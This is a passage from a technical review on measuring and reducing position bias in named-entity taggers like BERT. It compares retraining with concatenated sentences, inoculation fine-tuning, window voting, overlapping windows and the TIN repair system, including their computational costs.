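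Suppose 100 sentences have a late name and 60 of them also have an early one. Using each sentence three times adds 200 late names, but also 120 early ones. The added late names are all repeats, so the tagger may just memorise the few it has.

Dropping examples with early names wastes data. To balance their retrieval training sets, Yu and colleagues cut each combination of document length and evidence position down to the size of the smallest, which left 8.5% of the examples. They could discard so many because a language model had written the queries, but people have to label most tagging data. In TweeBank, where only three or four inputs reach 50 words, the same procedure would leave almost nothing to train on.

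For these reasons, moving sentences to new positions is better than changing how often they occur. CP makes the positions more even without discarding any names or weighting some sentences more than others.

### Newer encoders and recent methods

RPP makes sense mainly for encoders with absolute position embeddings, such as BERT and RoBERTa. As *SeqPE* notes, shifting all positions equally has no effect on rotary encodings, so in a rotary encoder RPP would change only the words' distance from the CLS token.

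*Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) directly compares absolute and relative positions in a model that suggests the next word on the SwiftKey keyboard. With absolute positions, shifting the position numbers lowered the share of cases in which the right word was among the top three suggestions from 30.04% to 24.24%. With relative positions, the share rose from 29.13% to 30.09%. ModernBERT's labels also stayed the same in the padding experiments by Kasa and colleagues, but its padding was on the right, where it doesn't move the words.

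Rotary and relative models can still lose accuracy at late positions, as the duplication test showed for RoFormer and the relative versions of BERT. A random shift won't fix that, but random gaps between the position numbers might, since they change the distances between tokens. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) uses such gaps only when training language models. It gives the tokens of a short text sorted random numbers from a much wider range, and widens that range during training so the model can adapt gradually. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, use random fractional positions, such as 7.3, and report better results on texts longer than those in training. Their method works with rotary encodings but not directly with BERT, which has position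 vectors only for whole numbers.

Both papers are about helping language models handle longer texts, and neither tests taggers. Random gaps may also be riskier for a tagger, which relies heavily on the words next to a name and needs a signal that they are adjacent.

Changing the order of the text avoids this risk. *OpenDecoder* (2026) reports that, for language models that answer questions from several retrieved documents, shuffling the documents in training can reduce position bias. Khan and T's long training inputs had a similar effect on Laya, a ModernBERT encoder. CP or training on full windows is therefore the most sensible method to try first for a tagger built on ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3.

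## Checking the retrained tagger and comparing simpler remedies

CP cut BERT's loss in the duplication test on CoNLL-2003 by more than half. That alone is weak evidence that CP removed the position bias, because its training inputs closely resemble the test inputs. Ben Amor and colleagues join sentences with separators in both. CP can join a batch of sixteen 12-piece sentences into 209 tokens with sixteen separators, which is longer than ten copies of one such sentence. Only the repetition in the test is unfamiliar to the tagger. The tagger may have learned to treat each separator as the start of a new input, which wouldn't help it with running text that has no separators.

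RPP's smaller gain is better evidence in one way, because the RPP tagger was trained on single sentences and joined inputs were as new to it as to the ordinary tagger.

### A checking procedure

The developer should run the old and new taggers on the same inputs, ideally with several training runs of each, and make four checks:

| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Probes with a layout and filler absent from training | Whether the gain depends on joined sentences |
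| Natural long documents | Whether users will see the gain |
| The ordinary test set, plus very short inputs | Whether retraining did damage elsewhere |
| Precision and recall for each class, early and late | Losses that an average hides |

The fixed-length design without separators is a suitable new probe for a tagger retrained with CP. If the developer tries several versions of the tagger and keeps the one that does best on this probe, the probe no longer counts as held out, so another kind of filler is worth saving for the final test.

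Ghaddar and colleagues ran a check of this kind on taggers. They trained BERT-large to rely less on familiar names, then tested it on CoNLL-2003 text in which they had swapped entities at random, so that a place name might appear where a person's name belonged. F1 rose from 25.46 to 38.62, though the tagger was still wrong most of the time. The gain was similar to the one on their own test set of ambiguous names, which is good evidence that the training taught the tagger something general.

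Labelled long documents are scarce, but *Learning to Rank Context for Named Entity Recognition Using a Synthetic Dataset* (2023) uses the first chapters of 40 novels, with labels for persons, locations and organisations. A tagger trained on news will probably do worse on novels for reasons unrelated to position, so the useful comparison is between the old and new taggers on the same chapters.

Early positions need checking too, because the gap between early and late scores can shrink when early scores fall. For example, if recall falls from 92% to 88% at an early position and rises from 85% to 86% at a late one, the gap shrinks by five points, from seven to two. Only one of those five points comes from better recall at the late position.

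Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*. They fine-tuned a language model to rank 20 passages, spreading the relevant passages over all positions and giving more weight to rare combinations of input position and correct rank. Performance became nearly constant across positions, but it was lower than that of competing models when the relevant passage came in the first three or four places. The average score across their main datasets was still higher than that of a comparable model without the correction, at 52.4 against 51.6, and 52.0 against 49.8 when they shuffled the passages.

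The check by class matters for the same reason, as the lower precision for persons after RPP and CP on OntoNotes showed.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Before paying for full retraining, a developer can try a small dose. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, take a model that does well on its original test set and badly on a "challenge" set, and continue training it on a small number of challenge examples. They stop when the score on the original development set hasn't improved for five epochs, then measure both test scores again. The recall figures here are invented, for a tagger that starts at 92% on ordinary sentences and 85% on a late-position probe:

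| Ordinary | Probe | What Liu and colleagues would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 91% | The original training data lacked variety |
| 92% | 85% | The model has a weakness that exposure doesn't fix |
| 87% | 91% | The probe data conflicts with the original data in some way |

They found all three patterns in models older than BERT. In one challenge for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, they added "and true is true" to the second sentence. Training one model on a hundred of these examples, equal to less than 0.03% of the original training set, closed over 90% of the gap. Training on misspellings hardly helped.

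In a third challenge, which involved numbers, the models closed the whole gap but got worse on the original test. They almost certainly hadn't learned arithmetic from 100 examples. Of the challenge examples, 35% contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same label.

The question-answering result is the most relevant to position bias. The challenge set added a misleading sentence to the end of every passage. After training on 400 examples, one model had closed more than 60% of the gap but lost accuracy on ordinary passages. Liu and colleagues think it had learned to ignore the last sentence, so the training meant to fix one weakness had probably introduced a position bias.

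Later papers describe the same problem. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports that training RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered examples improved it on altered questions about tables but made it worse on the original ones. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) also discusses the risk of overfitting to quirks of the challenge set.

A developer who inoculates a tagger therefore has to vary the position of the target sentence. Otherwise the tagger may learn only that names occur at position 461. The filler also skews the labels. In the 494-token design, 480 tokens are filler without entities, so 97% of the labels are O, and Liu and colleagues warn that their method is uninformative when the labels are so skewed. The developer can avoid the skew by computing the loss only on the target sentence.

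The middle row of the table is the hardest to interpret for BERT, because training on a hundred examples may barely change many of its late position vectors. A lack of improvement could mean that there were too few examples, so it makes sense to try sets of several sizes, as Liu and colleagues did.

Inoculation could also test whether the loss on OntoNotes was mostly due to repetition. If training on a few hundred duplicated sentences closed the gap, repetition was probably the main cause.

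### Whether training on tests carries over to other tests

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, studied this question with BERT on three tasks. Each task had a large suite of tests, grouped by ability (such as giving the same answer despite a typo) and then into broader classes (such as robustness). They trained on some abilities and tested on others. The scores below are for models trained on ordinary data and tests together, and combine the share of tests passed with the score on ordinary data:

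| Task | No training on tests | New tests of trained abilities | Held-out abilities | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.94 | 94.15 | 90.97 | 80.07 |
| Paraphrase | 74.70 | 93.98 | 77.93 | 72.63 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.58 | 91.35 | 66.54 | 64.40 |

In reading comprehension, the task closest to tagging, the model's score rose by nearly 24 points on the abilities it had trained on and fell slightly on the others. A developer who looked only at new examples of the same tests would have thought the training was a great success.

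After ordinary training, further training on tests alone reduced the share of exactly correct answers on ordinary reading questions from 84.58% to 3.82%. Some models passed the tests that required an unchanged answer by always returning the first word, a full stop or nothing. Mixing in ordinary data mostly prevented this, and the plain mixture scored 85.45%.

A tagger can just as easily get a flip rate of zero by labeling every word O, since no label then changes when a sentence moves. Anyone who trains a tagger to give the same labels at every position should therefore keep the correct labels in the loss and check recall afterwards. CP carries less of this risk because every sentence in its inputs keeps its real labels. It has a narrower risk, listed in the table, that the tagger learns to pass one kind of test.

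Results on held-out abilities aren't always bad. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) found that training a hate speech detector on some functional tests improved accuracy on held-out ones, though accuracy on ordinary hate speech data fell. In *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) survey the same problem across several fields and find that most papers report more than one such measure but rarely discuss what role the measures should play in development. Tests for position bias should therefore use probes that differ in kind from the training inputs, since new sentences in the old layout are too easy.

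### Voting over several windows

Some remedies keep the tagger's weights and change only how it receives text. Luoma and Pyysalo propose Contextual Majority Voting (CMV). Their program starts a window at each sentence, so most sentences appear in many windows. CMV gives each word the label it received most often across those windows. Adding up the label probabilities instead made little difference.

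The obvious comparison is with a method they call First, which runs the same windows but keeps only the labels for the sentence at the start of each. Single is a tagger trained and tested on separate sentences. These are F1 scores on the test sets:

| Language | Single | First | CMV |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.70 | 93.44 | 93.42 |
| Dutch | 91.53 | 93.21 | 93.19 |
| Finnish | 91.42 | 93.39 | 93.66 |
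| German | 83.64 | 85.21 | 85.63 |
| Spanish | 87.66 | 87.06 | 87.89 |

On the development sets, CMV beat First in 281 of 288 combinations of model and training settings. These results are far from independent, because the 48 combinations for each model share the same development sentences, and a count of wins doesn't measure the size of the gain. On the test sets, which are more informative, CMV tied with First in English and Dutch and scored 0.3 to 0.8 points higher in the other languages. Except in Spanish, most of the improvement over Single came from the surrounding text, not the vote.

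These taggers had also trained on full windows, so they probably had little position bias already. For a tagger with a strong bias, voting can do worse than First. Suppose the tagger recognises a name only when the sentence starts before position 200, and the sentence appears at evenly spaced positions in a 512-token window. Only about 39% of the votes are right, so CMV returns the wrong label, while First would return the right one.

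In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem in image classification. Averaging predictions over altered copies of an image could raise overall accuracy while turning many correct predictions into errors. Luoma and Pyysalo suggest giving more weight to predictions from the middle of the window. A developer with position scores from a probe could instead give most weight to the positions where the tagger does best.

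### Overlapping windows

A simpler method is to cut the document into short, overlapping windows. If each window has W tokens and starts S tokens after the start of the previous one, neighbouring windows share W − S tokens. The Marathi experiment in *Named Entity Recognition using Sliding Window Approach* used W = 20 with S = 15, and the same proportions for its larger windows.

The steady F1 scores in that experiment are encouraging. The paper states that windowing beats the ordinary approach, but the size of the gain is unknown because the paper gives no score for the same documents without windows. The paper also acknowledges that its documents are artificial.

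When two windows disagree about a word, the program keeps the label from the later one. With W = 20 and S = 15, the five shared tokens come last in the earlier window and first in the later one, so the program always keeps the label made with almost no text on the left. An easy improvement would be to keep the label from the window in which the word is farther from an edge. *Toward General Semantic Chunking* (2026), a paper on dividing long documents into topics, averages the probabilities in the overlap. It also cuts its longest training documents in the same way so that training matches use.

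### Finding and repairing inconsistent labels

*Automated Testing and Improvement of Named Entity Recognition Systems* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presents TIN, a system that needs only a tagger's inputs and labels. TIN changes a sentence in ways that shouldn't affect the entities' labels, such as replacing a verb, turning a statement into a question or swapping two people's names, and flags any label that changes. A manual check of 784 flagged sentence pairs from four taggers, including services from Amazon and Microsoft, found real errors in 702.

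To repair a flagged label, TIN uses BERT to suggest similar names, substitutes each one into the original sentence, and runs the tagger again. If the flagged entity is "BBC News", the substitutes might include "CNN News" and "Fox News". TIN then takes a weighted vote, so if the tagger labels most of the substitutes as organisations, TIN relabels "BBC News" as an organisation too.

The researchers checked 1,017 flagged labels from Amazon's tagger and found that 498 were wrong. TIN corrected 275 of these but made 63 correct labels wrong, a net reduction in errors of (275 − 63)/498, or 42.6%. Across the four taggers, the net reduction ranged from 26.8% to 50.6%, and TIN made 12.1% to 19.5% of the correct labels wrong.

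These percentages apply only to flagged entities, about half of which were wrong. If 80 out of 1,000 ordinary entities were wrong, the same repair would fix 44 labels and break 112 at the rates for Amazon's tagger. The real damage might be smaller, because entities that TIN doesn't flag are probably easier, but the example is a good reason to repair only labels that have been flagged.

None of TIN's changes moves a sentence to another position or adds text around it. A developer could add such a change to find position errors, but TIN's repair would still suit them poorly because the substitute names stand in the same late position as the original. A tagger that misses most names there will also miss most of the substitutes, and the vote will leave the error in place. Moving the sentence to an early position and labelling it again would make more sense.

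### Choosing a remedy

Retraining costs a lot once, while the other remedies cost a little or a lot for every document. This table assumes sentences of 20 word pieces and a 512-token window:

| Remedy | Tokens processed per word piece of text | Needs the weights and labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | About 1 | Yes |
| Labelling each sentence separately | 1.1 | No |
| Overlapping windows, 25% overlap | 1.3 | No |
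| First or CMV | About 26 | No |
| TIN | Depends on how many labels it flags | No |

CMV takes practically the same computing time as First, because it uses labels that First produces but discards. Using fewer windows would save time, but Luoma and Pyysalo leave the effect on accuracy to future work.

Suppose the training set has 300,000 word pieces, CP multiplies the tokens by 16, training takes five epochs, and a training step takes three times as much computation as labelling the same text. Retraining then takes as much computation as labelling 72 million tokens. First or CMV would need that much extra computation after about 3 million word pieces of documents, and overlapping windows after more than 200 million. These figures leave out staff time and the cost of annotating data, which may well be larger than the computing bill.

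With these costs in mind, a reasonable order of decisions is:

1. If the drop on users' own documents is below the agreed threshold, leave the tagger alone.
2. If the tagger learned from single sentences, try labelling sentences separately or in short overlapping windows. Marcińczuk's sentence-trained taggers did better on separate sentences than on filled windows, so this may be enough. It is also open to users of a hosted service.
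3. If the short inputs lose too much useful context, retrain with full windows of real text, or with CP if only single sentences are available. This is the best choice for a large and steady flow of documents, provided the new tagger passes all four checks.
4. If retraining is impossible and the volume is small, use First when the tagger does worse at late positions. Use CMV when errors vary from place to place without a clear direction.
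5. Use TIN to choose labels for a person to review, and let it change them automatically only if a labelled sample shows that it fixes more than it breaks.

Qiao and colleagues note that fine-tuning and methods applied at prediction time can work together, so a developer who has retrained a tagger can still add overlapping windows for documents longer than 512 tokens.
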